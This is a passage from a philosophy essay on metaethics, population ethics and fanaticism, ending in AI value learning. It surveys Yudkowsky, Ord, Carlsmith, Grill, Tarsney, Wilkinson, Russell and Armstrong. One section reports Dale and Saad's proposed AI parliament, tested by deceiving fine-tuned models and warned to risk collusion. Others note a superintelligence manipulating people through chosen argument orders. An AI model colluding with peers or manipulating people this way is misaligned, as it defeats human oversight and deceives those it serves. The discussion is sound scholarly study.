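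*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* develops a similar view that gives emotions a larger role. Sweetness seems to be response-dependent, since brownies wouldn't be sweet if our taste were different. Wrongness doesn't seem to be, because most people think that torturing someone for pleasure would be wrong even if we felt differently about it. The philosopher Neil Levy reports findings that children make a similar distinction early. They tended to accept that a teacher's permission made it okay for a boy to wear a dress to school, but not for one child to hit another.

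The alternative is to treat wrongness as response-enabled, a term from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, whose example is the word "oval". Ovals have no simple mathematical definition, and a mathematician with no interest in eggs would have no reason to group them together. We group them because they look egg-shaped to us. But if our eyesight made eggs look square, they would still be oval, because they would still have the same shape. The two kinds of property differ as follows:

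- **Response-dependent:** in any world, a thing is sweet if and only if people *in that world* would judge it sweet under normal conditions.
- **Response-enabled:** in any world, a thing is oval if and only if it has a shape that people *in the actual world* would judge oval under normal conditions.

If wrongness works like ovalness, our emotions pick out a complicated set of natural features, such as causing pain for fun, and an act with those features is wrong no matter how anyone feels about it. A person without moral feelings could learn to identify wrong acts, but only by studying which acts the rest of us call wrong.

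Fixing the standard to our actual values also fills a gap in Blackburn's defence of expressivism. He says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, not because we disapprove. But a baker can likewise say that brownies are sweet because they contain sugar, not because of our tastebuds, and their sweetness still varies with our taste. Blackburn therefore needs a further difference between "sweet" and "wrong", and the word "actual" in the second definition provides one. That difference doesn't show that our feelings picked out the right features, though. People with different feelings would have picked out a different set, and neither set is more natural from the standpoint of physics.

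### Toby Ord's questions

In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Ord tried to find out what the fixed question was. He wrote Q_P for the question a person P is asking, so that "I should do X" means that X answers Q_P. He then asked whether, if P's preferences change next year, she will mean something different by "should" or will have been wrong at one of the two times.

Yudkowsky replied that asking where Q_P comes from could mean several things. Evolution and culture cause P to have her question, and an AI could learn it by examining her brain. If P wants to know what justifies an answer, she can only appeal to the question itself. This didn't tell Ord what the question contained, so he proposed a simplified case. Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure equally, and no further arguments would change her mind.

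Suppose Mary can enjoy a treat alone and get 10 units of pleasure, or share it with four others, so that each of the five gets 4 units. She should keep it by her present values, since she gets 10 units instead of 4, but share it by the values she would reach, since the total is 20 instead of 10.

Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. He called the result of extrapolating this question EV_Q_Mary, and thought that "should" in ordinary speech refers to it. On this view, Mary should share the treat, although she doesn't know it yet. This is close to Ord's original summary, that "I should do X" means I would try to do X if I were fully informed. The two differ when we imagine Mary after a murder pill, because Ord's summary then depends on what the altered Mary would do, while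 Yudkowsky's answer still depends on the question the actual Mary is asking.

Ord also asked whether it matters if Mary is strongly opposed to changing her values. Yudkowsky thought she could reject a drug, because a drug isn't an argument. But he noted that religious fundamentalists may want their values never to change. He would at least count responsiveness to factual arguments as always valid, and he acknowledged that this was his own moral judgement. So if we extrapolate the fundamentalists' values this way, the result depends partly on Yudkowsky's values.

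In Ord's hardest case, a person's values change twice. Before each change, she approves of the values she will have next, but at the start she doesn't approve of the values she will end up with. Ord asked whether two good changes had added up to a bad one. Yudkowsky called it progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization.

For example, someone who never lies might be glad to become a person who tells white lies to spare people's feelings. That kinder person might be glad to become someone who lies to protect a friend from a fair punishment, which would appal her original self. If each new self needs approval only from the one before, enough small steps could lead almost anywhere, perhaps even to the values the murder pill would produce. If the original self must approve of every later one, a Greek who admired death in battle could never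 come to hold a view that would have shocked him at the start. Yudkowsky's answer favours judging each step separately, but it sets no limit on how far the steps can go.

### Whose values, and when

Arbital fixes the meaning of "right" separately for each person at each moment. This answers the kicked-dog argument, since the person imagining a society of dog-kickers has definite values to judge it by. But someone building an AI has to decide whose values to use, and from what date.

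Programmers in our world, and programmers in a world where everyone loves murder even after careful reflection, could each build an AI and permanently fix its standard to their own extrapolated values. Our AI would condemn murder in either world, and theirs would promote it in either world. Neither AI could raise its score by changing its makers' values. As a theory of what "right" means, fixing the standard this way stops verdicts from varying with people's wants. But what a machine designed this way pursues still depends on the values its makers had when they built it.

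A defender can fairly reply that designers have only their own values to start from. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks who have to program an AI. They could tell it to promote glorious death in battle, which would be terrible, or to find out what they would want if they knew more. The second instruction is clearly better, even though both start from Greek values.

One commenter asked what an AI should do if the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogrammed everyone to enjoy murdering and being murdered. It could keep using people's earlier values and stop the murders, or it could recalibrate to their new values and create more people to kill. Another commenter wanted the AI to change everyone back, and wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. The first commenter replied that a time traveller from 1800 could have dismissed arguments against slavery in the same way.

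An AI that keeps recalibrating to people's values may gain by changing them. If it fixes the values once instead, it may preserve the mistakes people were making at the time. Extrapolation is meant to reduce that risk. A slaveholder in 1800 had not weighed every argument against slavery, so locking in his extrapolated values needn't lock in his opinion of slavery. But this helps the slaves only if more knowledge and argument would have changed his mind, which nobody can check.

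### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water is not H₂O", they aren't contradicting us, because they use "water" to refer to that other liquid.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later made a similar argument about moral words. People on their Moral Twin Earth use "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame each other, but they apply it according to different values. Suppose our values forbid killing one person to save five, and theirs require it. If each group's word is fixed to its own values, we speak truly when we say the killing isn't right, and so do they when they say it is. The two groups would disagree no more than Earth and Twin Earth do about water. But most people feel that the groups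 do disagree, and that at least one of them is mistaken.

Yudkowsky's discussion of the pie suggests part of a reply. People who argue about what is fair may share a standard but misapply it. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of three people alive, someone might wrongly infer that they should divide it equally instead of drawing lots. People may also be mistaken about the facts, such as how many pies there are. They talk past each other only if they attach different standards to the word "fair". Yudkowsky thought we share a moral frame of reference with the ancient Greeks, so most human disputes could still be real disagreements.

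But he also said that reflection might not lead everyone to the same values. Suppose Bob and Jane argue about abortion, and unlimited reflection would lead them to different conclusions. On the fixed reading, they may never have disagreed. It seems odd that whether they disagree today depends on how they would respond to thousands of arguments neither has heard.

Arbital accepts that a machine devoted to making paperclips doesn't disagree with us about what is right. It does whatever leads to the most paperclips, and no moral argument will persuade it to stop. Arbital therefore gives up the intuition that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a clear mistake. Giving this up is plausible for the paperclip machine, which has no use for the idea of rightness, but less plausible for people on Moral Twin Earth, who use their word "right" for the same purposes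 as we use ours.

A defender could say that we and they disagree about what to do, even if our words mean different things. If one of us and one of them had to decide together whether to kill the one person, the two would have a real conflict. This explains much of the feeling of disagreement, but it doesn't imply that either side is mistaken. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought his position was usually called moral relativism or, more technically, anti-realism. Arbital calls its theory realist because there is a fact about which acts each person's function favours, but nothing in the theory makes one person's function more correct than another's.

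The fixed reading also seems to make people infallible about their deepest values. If "right" refers to whatever my deepest values favour, I can be sure without investigation that my deepest values are right. A defender can reply that I may be badly wrong about what those values are. This reply allows for a decent person who mistakenly supports a cruel policy, but not for a person whose deepest values are cruel and who is wrong to have them.

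### The order of the arguments

A name must refer to one thing, so "right" can name the result of extrapolating someone's values only if there is one result. Even ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 orders, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments that people who heard the same arguments in different orders might end up with quite different values.

Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in ordinary life, where anyone who tells you a true fact that affects your morality is helping you. But a superintelligence could search a vast number of sequences of true facts for one that led you to almost any conclusion. One commenter said Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, but said he would trust others to give him drugs.

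His main idea was to follow every order and see how far the results agree. Suppose argument A would persuade Ann to care about insects, argument B would persuade her to distrust her sympathy for them, and whichever she hears first would make her dismiss the other. A comes first in one of the two orders, so half the orders lead her to care about insects. Then suppose someone splits B into two shorter arguments, either of which would make her dismiss A if she heard it first. There are now six orders, and A comes first in only two. If Ann's extrapolated values depended on the share of orders that led to them, her concern for insects would fall from a half to a third because of how someone had divided up an argument, which is surely an irrelevant fact.

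A designer could avoid this by using only the conclusions that every order supports. Splitting B then makes no difference, because the orders lead to different conclusions either way. But this method gives no answer about insects, and it may give none about many of the questions people most want help with.

It also leaves open what counts as an argument. One commenter asked whether hitting someone with an iron rod would count. Arbital notes that some patterns of spiralling pixels might change a person's mind by effectively hacking their brain, so the extrapolation should include only arguments that meet conditions the person would endorse. But we can't find out what the person would endorse after extrapolation until we know how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky recognised this risk of circularity and said the procedure must start from the person's present question and define each step before using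 it. He added that the choice of procedure is itself a moral guess.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises similar problems for the broader view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. This had been something like Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, but he worried about circularity, indeterminacy and what he calls passivity. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the view can't provide the privileged and authoritative standard that some people hope for. He thinks nobody can forever try to approximate who they would become under ideal conditions, and that people have to create themselves actively, often in the here and now.

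This is a serious problem for anyone who wants extrapolation to settle every moral question. It matters less for the murder pill, because most people would probably condemn murdering children after hearing almost any sequence of honest arguments.

### Values that evolution shaped

Someone considering the murder pill can judge it by the values they have now. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, instead describe a pill you have already taken. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

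In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of a pill of this kind. According to these arguments, our values are unjustified because natural selection strongly influenced them and favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it matched any moral truth. Some of these arguments apply to all moral values, and others to particular ones, such as favouring our own species.

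The fixed reading has more trouble with a pill that someone has already taken. If someone secretly gave you the murder pill last year, your actual values are now the altered ones, and fixing "right" to your present brain would fix it to those values. A defender could use your values from before the pill instead, but humans have no earlier set of values to substitute for the ones evolution gave us.

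Some philosophers think that this kind of argument supports views on which morality depends on our attitudes. An evolutionary argument can't show that we are wrong about etiquette, for instance, because our attitudes determine what etiquette requires. The philosopher Sharon Street used a debunking argument to support the view that moral facts are those that a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. If she is right, we don't need to explain how evolution happened to lead us to a moral truth that is independent of our attitudes.

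Dale and Saad doubt that this protects our values completely. Suppose a person thinks that wasting food is always wrong, and that moral facts are whatever she would accept after reflecting with full information. Full information includes how evolution shaped her attitude to food, and learning this might lead her to give up the belief. Evidence about evolution would then be evidence that wasting food is sometimes fine. They add that evolution might also have produced the theory that morality depends on our attitudes.

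A defender of extrapolated volition can accept the food example, since more knowledge is supposed to change people's minds. But the example makes it harder to predict where extrapolation will lead, which is dangerous in practice. Suppose an AI learns that people favour their own species because of tribal instincts, and rightly gives that attitude less weight. It might then discard people's concern for their friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, provided people can correct it later.

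They therefore propose a parliament of AIs with different architectures, training or outlooks. No member would have power alone, and the parliament could act only if most or all members agreed. They suggest testing this with three copies of the language model GPT-4, fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give the members fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

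If each member had a 10 percent chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the chance of all three being fooled would be one in a thousand. But copies of one model may well fall for the same argument, and if they were always fooled together, the chance would still be 10 percent. Dale and Saad recommend making the members as different as possible, and warn that letting them debate could lead to groupthink or collusion. They acknowledge that the design relies on inaction being safe, which is not the case on a motorway, and that a large parliament that needed unanimity might never act. They say that whether the proposal would work is largely an empirical question, and they report no results from the test.

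Requiring agreement has much the same strengths and weaknesses here as in Yudkowsky's idea of following the arguments in every order. It gives some protection against a conclusion that depends on one clever argument or one gullible member, but none against a mistake that all the members share. AIs that learned their values from human writing could easily share a mistake that evolution gave to nearly everyone.

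## Making the value of a life depend on unaffected lives elsewhere

Average utilitarianism is the best-known example of a fixed standard that depends on irrelevant facts. It scores an outcome by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A person's welfare is a number for how well their whole life goes, positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than no life at all.

Suppose a couple can have a child whose welfare would be 10 and, to keep the numbers small, we count only the child and ten ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians all had a welfare of 50, the child lowers the average from 50 to 510/11, or about 46.4, so having the child makes the world worse. If they all had a welfare of 2, the child raises the average from 2 to 30/11, or about 2.7, so having the child makes the world better.

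The child is equally happy in both cases, and nothing the couple do can affect anyone in ancient Egypt, but the ranking of their options changes. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit restated it using ancient Egypt in 1984. Grill (2023) points out in *The Sum of Averages* that new discoveries in Egyptology could reveal that a birth we thought was good made things worse.

Grill still sees some appeal in averages. Total welfare may be large only because very many people have lives barely worth living, while a high average means that a population is generally doing well. Many people also don't mind how many future people there are, as long as humanity continues and there are enough people for rich and varied lives.

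The Egyptians matter no less in a realistic population, even though one birth hardly changes an average over billions of people, because only the comparison between options counts. Suppose N unaffected people have an average welfare of m. Adding k people with total welfare W changes the average by (W − km)/(N + k). When N is huge, N + k is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends almost entirely on W − km. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that average utilitarianism then comes close to critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds a fixed level.

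In this case the level is m, the average welfare of the unaffected people. If m is 50, adding three people at 55 is better than adding one at 60, because 3 × 5 is more than 10. If m is 58, adding the one person is better, because 2 is more than 3 × −3. The number of Egyptians hardly matters when the population is large, but their average welfare still determines whom we should add.

### Averaging within each generation

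Grill proposes averaging only over people born at about the same time, and then adding up the averages. If aₜ is the average lifetime welfare of people born in period t, the value of a population is

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

A period might last a year. The Egyptians then add the same constant whether or not the couple have their child, so they no longer affect the choice.

Grill counts people only in the period of their birth because counting them in every year they live can make an early death count as an improvement. Suppose one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90. A second can either live for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50 or die at 70 with a lifetime welfare of 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 every year, and the yearly averages sum to 5,600. If the second dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, and the sum is 5,730. The early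 death harms the second person and benefits nobody, but it raises the sum by 130.

On Grill's view, the value of a birth still depends on other people born in the same period. He admits it seems implausible that his own life has less value the happier his brother is, but he finds this kind of dependence easier to accept for people who don't exist yet. He thinks that if we discovered the population in 2207 would be twice as large as we expected, a benefit to someone born that year could be worth half as much as we had thought.

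Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that being born at the same time doesn't make one life relevant to another. An ancient Mesoamerican woman could not reach the Egyptians across the Atlantic or even know that they existed, but on Grill's view their happiness could make it bad for her to have a happy child. If other species count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, so that their child joins a smaller group and raises its average more.

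People in distant galaxies would count too, and special relativity makes it unclear which of them belong to our generation. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of events that are far enough apart. To calculate the sum of averages, we must therefore either treat one observer's clock as the standard or let the value of a population depend on how fast the observer is moving.

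The sum of averages can also prefer an outcome in which everyone is worse off. In this example from Tarsney and colleagues, outcome B reduces each person's welfare by 1 and delays one person's birth:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Person i | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person j | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Person k | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
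| Average in period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average in period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Moving person j from the first period to the second raises the average in both, because j is below average in the first and above average in the second. The comedian Will Rogers described the same effect when he joked that the Okies raised the average intelligence in both states when they left Oklahoma for California.

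This is worse than the problem Grill set out to solve. Ordinary average utilitarianism at least prefers outcome A, in which the same three people exist and all have better lives. Economists who study climate change often use similar sums of averages, partly because they are easy to compute, so the error could also affect policy.

Tarsney and colleagues don't think unaffected people are always irrelevant. Someone who cares about equality within a community might object to creating a child who would be much worse off than the neighbours. The neighbours' welfare, unlike the Egyptians', is then connected to something that may matter. But we can't improve Grill's view by grouping people according to such connections. A chain of morally significant relationships may link you to an ancient Egyptian with whom you have no such relationship yourself. So no division of humanity into separate groups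 will put people together exactly when they are relevant to each other.

### How ignoring unaffected people leads to addition

Separability is the condition that unaffected people never change a ranking. Let X ⊕ Z be the outcome that contains everyone in X and everyone in Z. A ranking is separable if, for any X, Y and Z,

X ⊕ Z is at least as good as Y ⊕ Z exactly when X is at least as good as Y.

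For example, let X be the couple with their child, Y the couple without a child, and Z the population of ancient Egypt. Average utilitarianism can rank X above Y but X ⊕ Z below Y ⊕ Z, so it isn't separable, although it is invariant under swapping people. Total utilitarianism is separable because it adds everyone's welfare, so Z contributes the same amount to both sides.

There is also a theorem in the other direction. Tarsney and colleagues explain that full separability leads to an additive function if we accept four further conditions:

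- **Anonymity:** the ranking is invariant under swapping people.
- **Completeness:** we can compare any two outcomes.
- **Pareto:** if the same people exist in two outcomes and everyone is better off in the first, the first is better.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.

The function then has the form

V = [f(w₁) − f(c)] + [f(w₂) − f(c)] + … + [f(wₙ) − f(c)]

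where wᵢ is the welfare of person i, f is an increasing function and c is the level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Total utilitarianism sets f(w) = w and c = 0. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are badly off. With f(w) = √w, for instance, raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else from 9 to 16.

Roughly, the theorem works by using one person's gain to measure another's. Suppose that raising Ann from 10 to 12 would be exactly as good as raising Ben from 20 to 21. Given separability, this remains true whoever else exists and however well they live. We can then find the further gain to Ann, starting from 12, that would also be as good as raising Ben from 20 to 21, and so mark off equal steps along her scale of welfare. Anonymity gives everyone the same scale. Since no step depends on other people's welfare, we can add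 up the steps. The same reasoning fixes c, the level at which a new life is neutral, because that level can't depend on who else exists.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives another argument for a function that adds across both people and possible states of the world, without assuming that society or individuals maximise expected utility. It derives the function from two weak conditions, one about options that do better in each state and one about options that do better for each individual.

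The usual drawback of adding up welfare is the repugnant conclusion, that for any population there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Ten people at welfare 50 have a total of 500, while 50,001 people at 0.01 have a total of 500.01, so the second population is better according to total utilitarianism. If we started with ten billion people at 50, a large enough population at 0.01 would still be better.

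Setting c at 5 avoids this, because each life at 0.01 then lowers the score. But adding four people with a welfare of 1 also lowers the score, by 16, while adding one person with a welfare of −10 lowers it by only 15. This leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that it would be better to create someone whose life is worse than nothing than four people whose lives are worth living.

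Giving up separability needn't help, because average utilitarianism has the same problem. If ten people have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at 1 lowers it to 5.5, so average utilitarianism favors adding the person with negative welfare. Summing the averages of each generation leads to this conclusion and to the repugnant conclusion, since enough generations of lives barely worth living can make the sum as high as we like. So the repugnant conclusion is a reason to doubt the additive functions that imply it, but not a reason to prefer averages.

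Tarsney and Thomas (2024) think the choice between adding and averaging also bears on how much importance we should give to the long-term survival of civilization. They observe that if value is additive, a benefit to enough people can outweigh almost any other consideration, while average utilitarianism may treat the same benefit as a small improvement however many people it reaches.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

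Very large populations can also outweigh very small probabilities. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes someone with $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and a donation to it has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, favours the positronium research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

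Fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize can always make up for a small probability. More exactly, for any probability ε above zero and any modest value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. If we maximise the expected number of lives saved, a one in a million chance of saving more than a million lives is better than saving one life for certain.

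Most people find this hard to accept. Wilkinson thinks we shouldn't rely on that reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. This is a reason to be cautious about the reaction, but it doesn't show that we underrate tiny chances of enormous prizes.

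He also gives a step-by-step argument, which he credits to Nick Beckstead. Saving ten billion people with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying that probability by 0.999999 again to save vastly more people also seems better, and so on. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

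An opponent of fanaticism can reject one of the trades. Some writers ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, and others cap utility, so that no prize is large enough to make up for a tiny chance. Wilkinson accepts that rejecting a trade may seem less bad than accepting fanaticism. He therefore also objects that his opponents' rankings depend on remote events that nobody can affect.

### From ancient Egypt to the Indus Valley

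A limit on utility can make ancient history matter quite directly. Suppose that an outcome's utility is v/(v + 100), where v is the total value of everything that ever happens. Utility then approaches 1 but never reaches it. A charity can produce 10 units of value for certain or take a 5 percent chance of producing 1,000:

| Value of events in ancient Egypt | Utility of the safe option | Expected utility of the gamble |
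|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.9099 | 0.9113 |

The charity should choose the safe option if the Egyptians contributed nothing and gamble if they contributed 1,000, because the curve is steep at low values and much flatter at high ones.

We could avoid this by requiring what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the condition that adding the same known value to every possible outcome never changes a ranking. But he shows that anyone who accepts this condition and rejects fanaticism must let rankings depend on their *uncertainty* about remote events.

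His argument uses a principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if, for each level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. The principle holds in most theories of decision-making, including many that allow people to be cautious about risk.

Suppose someone thinks that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a prize V is no better than 1 unit of value for certain, however large V is. She is very unsure how good or bad the distant past was. Her probabilities for its value follow a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 1,000, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are fairly likely. Neither option changes the past, and the past's value is independent of whether the gamble pays off.

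She can now ask how likely the total value of the world is to be at least 0. If she plays safe, the probability is about 0.5003, because the total reaches 0 if the past was worth at least −1. If she gambles, the probability is about 0.5005, because the total reaches 0 if the past was worth at least 0 or if she wins a large enough prize. When the past was worth less than 0, one extra unit is rarely enough to bring the total up to 0, but the prize nearly always is. When V is large enough, the gamble is also at least as likely as the safe option to reach every other level. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance, even though she would not have thought so if she had known the value of the past.

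Wilkinson applies this to the Indus Valley Civilization, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Archaeologists know even less about it than about ancient Egypt, so there is more research left to do. His Indology objection has four steps:

1. If fanaticism is false, there is a safe option that is at least as good as some gamble (or at any rate not worse), however large the gamble's prize.
2. By Background Independence, learning the exact value of events in the Indus Valley would not make the gamble better than the safe option, whatever that value was.
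3. By stochastic dominance, the gamble is better while she is uncertain about those events in the right way.
4. So she should now judge the gamble better, although she knows that any discovery that settled the question would make her withdraw that judgement.

Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. Spending years digging in the Indus Valley seems pointless for someone who already knows which judgement she would reach.

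An opponent could reply that nobody's uncertainty about the ancient world is that wide. But Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the whole universe is that wide, partly because we don't know how many inhabited planets it contains. If Tarsney is right, stochastic dominance already favours many gambles with chances as low as one in a billion, and people who reject fanaticism would have to accept many gambles of the kind they hoped to avoid.

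### Fanatics have the same problem

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that the Indology objection also works against fanatics. His argument uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 happy lives if this takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so someone who maximises it prefers playing the game to receiving any fixed number of lives. Fanaticism implies that there are gambles like this, each better than any of its possible prizes, though under some theories the prizes must be larger.

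Take two independent games and add one life to every prize in the second. By stochastic dominance, the second game is better. But suppose we learn its result before the first game is played, and the prize is 1,025 lives. The first game is better than 1,025 lives for certain. The same is true for any other result, so a fanatic who prefers the second game knows that she will give up this preference once she learns its prize, whatever it is.

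The Indology objection assumes that a judgement can't be right if every possible answer to some question would overturn it. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so no sound argument for fanaticism can use both as premises. This seems to me a decisive objection to the original argument, although it leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

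Separability has a similar difficulty once it covers risky prospects as well as certain outcomes. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a simple version of Russell's argument. Let H be a prospect in which a St Petersburg game takes place if a separate coin lands heads, and nobody comes into existence if it lands tails. T is the same prospect with heads and tails swapped. H and T give the same probabilities of the same numbers of lives, so they are equally good.

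Suppose that the number of happy lives in a distant galaxy also follows H and depends on the same coins. The totals are then as follows:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here and H in the distant galaxy | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T here and H in the distant galaxy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

T is now the better choice by stochastic dominance. But separability requires H and T to remain equally good, because our choice doesn't affect the distant galaxy. So no ranking can satisfy both principles if only the number of happy lives matters and there is no limit to how many there could be.

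Russell describes a way to keep separability and reject fanaticism by limiting how much value each part of the universe can contain. Suppose a region with n happy lives scores n/(n + 100), and we add the scores of our region and a distant one. What happens in the distant region then never changes the ranking of options that affect only ours. Fanaticism is also false, because the total can never exceed 2. Russell proves more generally that separability and stochastic dominance rule out fanaticism, given some modest assumptions about how the regions compare.

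But this function ignores distant people only by giving weight to which side of a boundary people live on. A hundred happy people in one region score 0.5, while fifty in each of two regions score about 0.67, even if everyone's life is equally good. How much a new life adds also depends on how many people already live in its region, which is much like the problem with Grill's generations.

Russell also considers a function that satisfies Background Independence without regions. If n happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, then adding b lives to every outcome multiplies every utility by 2⁻ᵇ, so the ranking stays the same. Utility can't rise above 0, which rules out fanaticism about good outcomes. But if we extend the formula to unhappy lives by making n negative, utility can fall without limit. A tiny chance of enough suffering then outweighs any fixed loss, so the function is fanatical about bad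 outcomes.

### Ignoring only independent facts

In a later paper, Wilkinson accepts that full separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance and replaces it with a weaker condition. Adding a background prospect Z must preserve the ranking of X and Y, but only when Z is probabilistically independent of both, so that learning how X or Y turned out would give us no information about Z. The condition doesn't cover the distant galaxy in the coin example, which depends on the same coins as our options. His argument for fanaticism still works because the uncertain past it relies on is independent of our options.

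Russell had considered a different restriction, to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson objects that rankings could then depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. He adds that realistic uncertainty about the past probably covers infinitely many possible values anyway.

A restriction to independent prospects needs some justification besides avoiding the contradiction. Wilkinson points out that if we learn the value of an independent background, we still have the same two options, with a constant added to every outcome. If the first option is better after every such shift, he thinks it should be better overall. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two St Petersburg games. If we learn that the second game yielded 1,025 lives, we are comparing the first game to a fixed number of lives, which is a different choice from the original one.

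This distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the original thought about Egypt, which was that distant people are irrelevant because we can't affect them. We can't affect the people in the distant galaxy either. Prospects here and far away may also be correlated in less artificial ways. For instance, someone who is unsure whether fish can suffer has the same uncertainty about modern and ancient fish. Wilkinson's condition doesn't require her to ignore the ancient fish when she makes a risky choice about modern ones.

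The weaker condition is also more demanding than it looks. Wilkinson acknowledges that, together with stochastic dominance, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. For example, a 51 percent chance of saving 200 people would be better than saving 100 for certain, because it saves 102 on average. Someone who merely wants to be cautious with people's lives would have to give up that caution to keep lives in ancient Egypt from affecting their judgments.

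When outcomes are certain, we can therefore ignore distant facts completely by adding up a value for each life and accepting the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. Under risk, an additive function with no upper limit can ignore known facts and independent uncertainties if we also accept fanaticism, but it can't ignore every distant prospect without violating stochastic dominance. We can't refute someone who rejects fanaticism merely by pointing out that her rankings sometimes depend on remote events, since a fanatic's do too. The objection to average utilitarianism is much stronger, because the couple deciding whether to have a child face no gamble, and a function that adds up welfare gives them the same answer whatever happened in Egypt.

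## How value learning lets irrelevant facts decide what is valued

Average utilitarianism makes wrongness depend on ancient Egypt through a formula that anyone can read. Many AI designers write no such formula and rely instead on value learning, in which the AI infers what to pursue from people's behaviour, answers or ratings. In one version, inverse reinforcement learning, the AI watches what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If Ann walks past two cafés to reach a third, the AI may infer that she likes the third one best.

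With value learning, designers don't have to state human values exactly, but an irrelevant fact can still determine which values the AI learns. The evidence may fit many different sets of values, so the choice between them has to depend on something else. If the AI can influence the evidence, what it learns can also depend on which goals are easy for it to achieve.

### The agent with a switch

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a very simple agent that can press two buttons, left and right. An outside observer controls a third button, the switch. The agent starts by pressing the left button every turn, and each time the observer presses the switch, the agent changes to the other button. It shuts off after a fixed number of turns.

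We now know everything about how the agent behaves, but not what it wants. Armstrong gives three plausible answers. Suppose the agent runs for ten turns and the observer presses the switch after the fourth, so that it presses left four times and right six times:

| What the agent might want | Its score | What the switch does on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| To press left | 4 out of 10 | Overrides the agent, like coercive brain surgery |
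| To press right | 6 out of 10 | Frees the agent, like a release from annoying social obligations |
| To press left after an even number of switches and right after an odd number | 10 out of 10 | Changes which button the agent enjoys |

An AI trying to help the agent would guard the switch on the first reading and press it immediately on the second. On the third, it would have no reason to do either. The third reading makes the value of a button depend on how often someone has pressed a switch, much as −10h + 20hs makes the value of harm depend on a statue. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether that dependence is a mistake, because all three readings predict every press correctly.

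Armstrong thinks people are in the same position. Drugs, brain surgery and many milder kinds of manipulation can change what a person does, so everyone has something like a switch. An observer has to decide whether pressing it overrides the person's values or gives the person new ones.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits the person when p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every possible situation.

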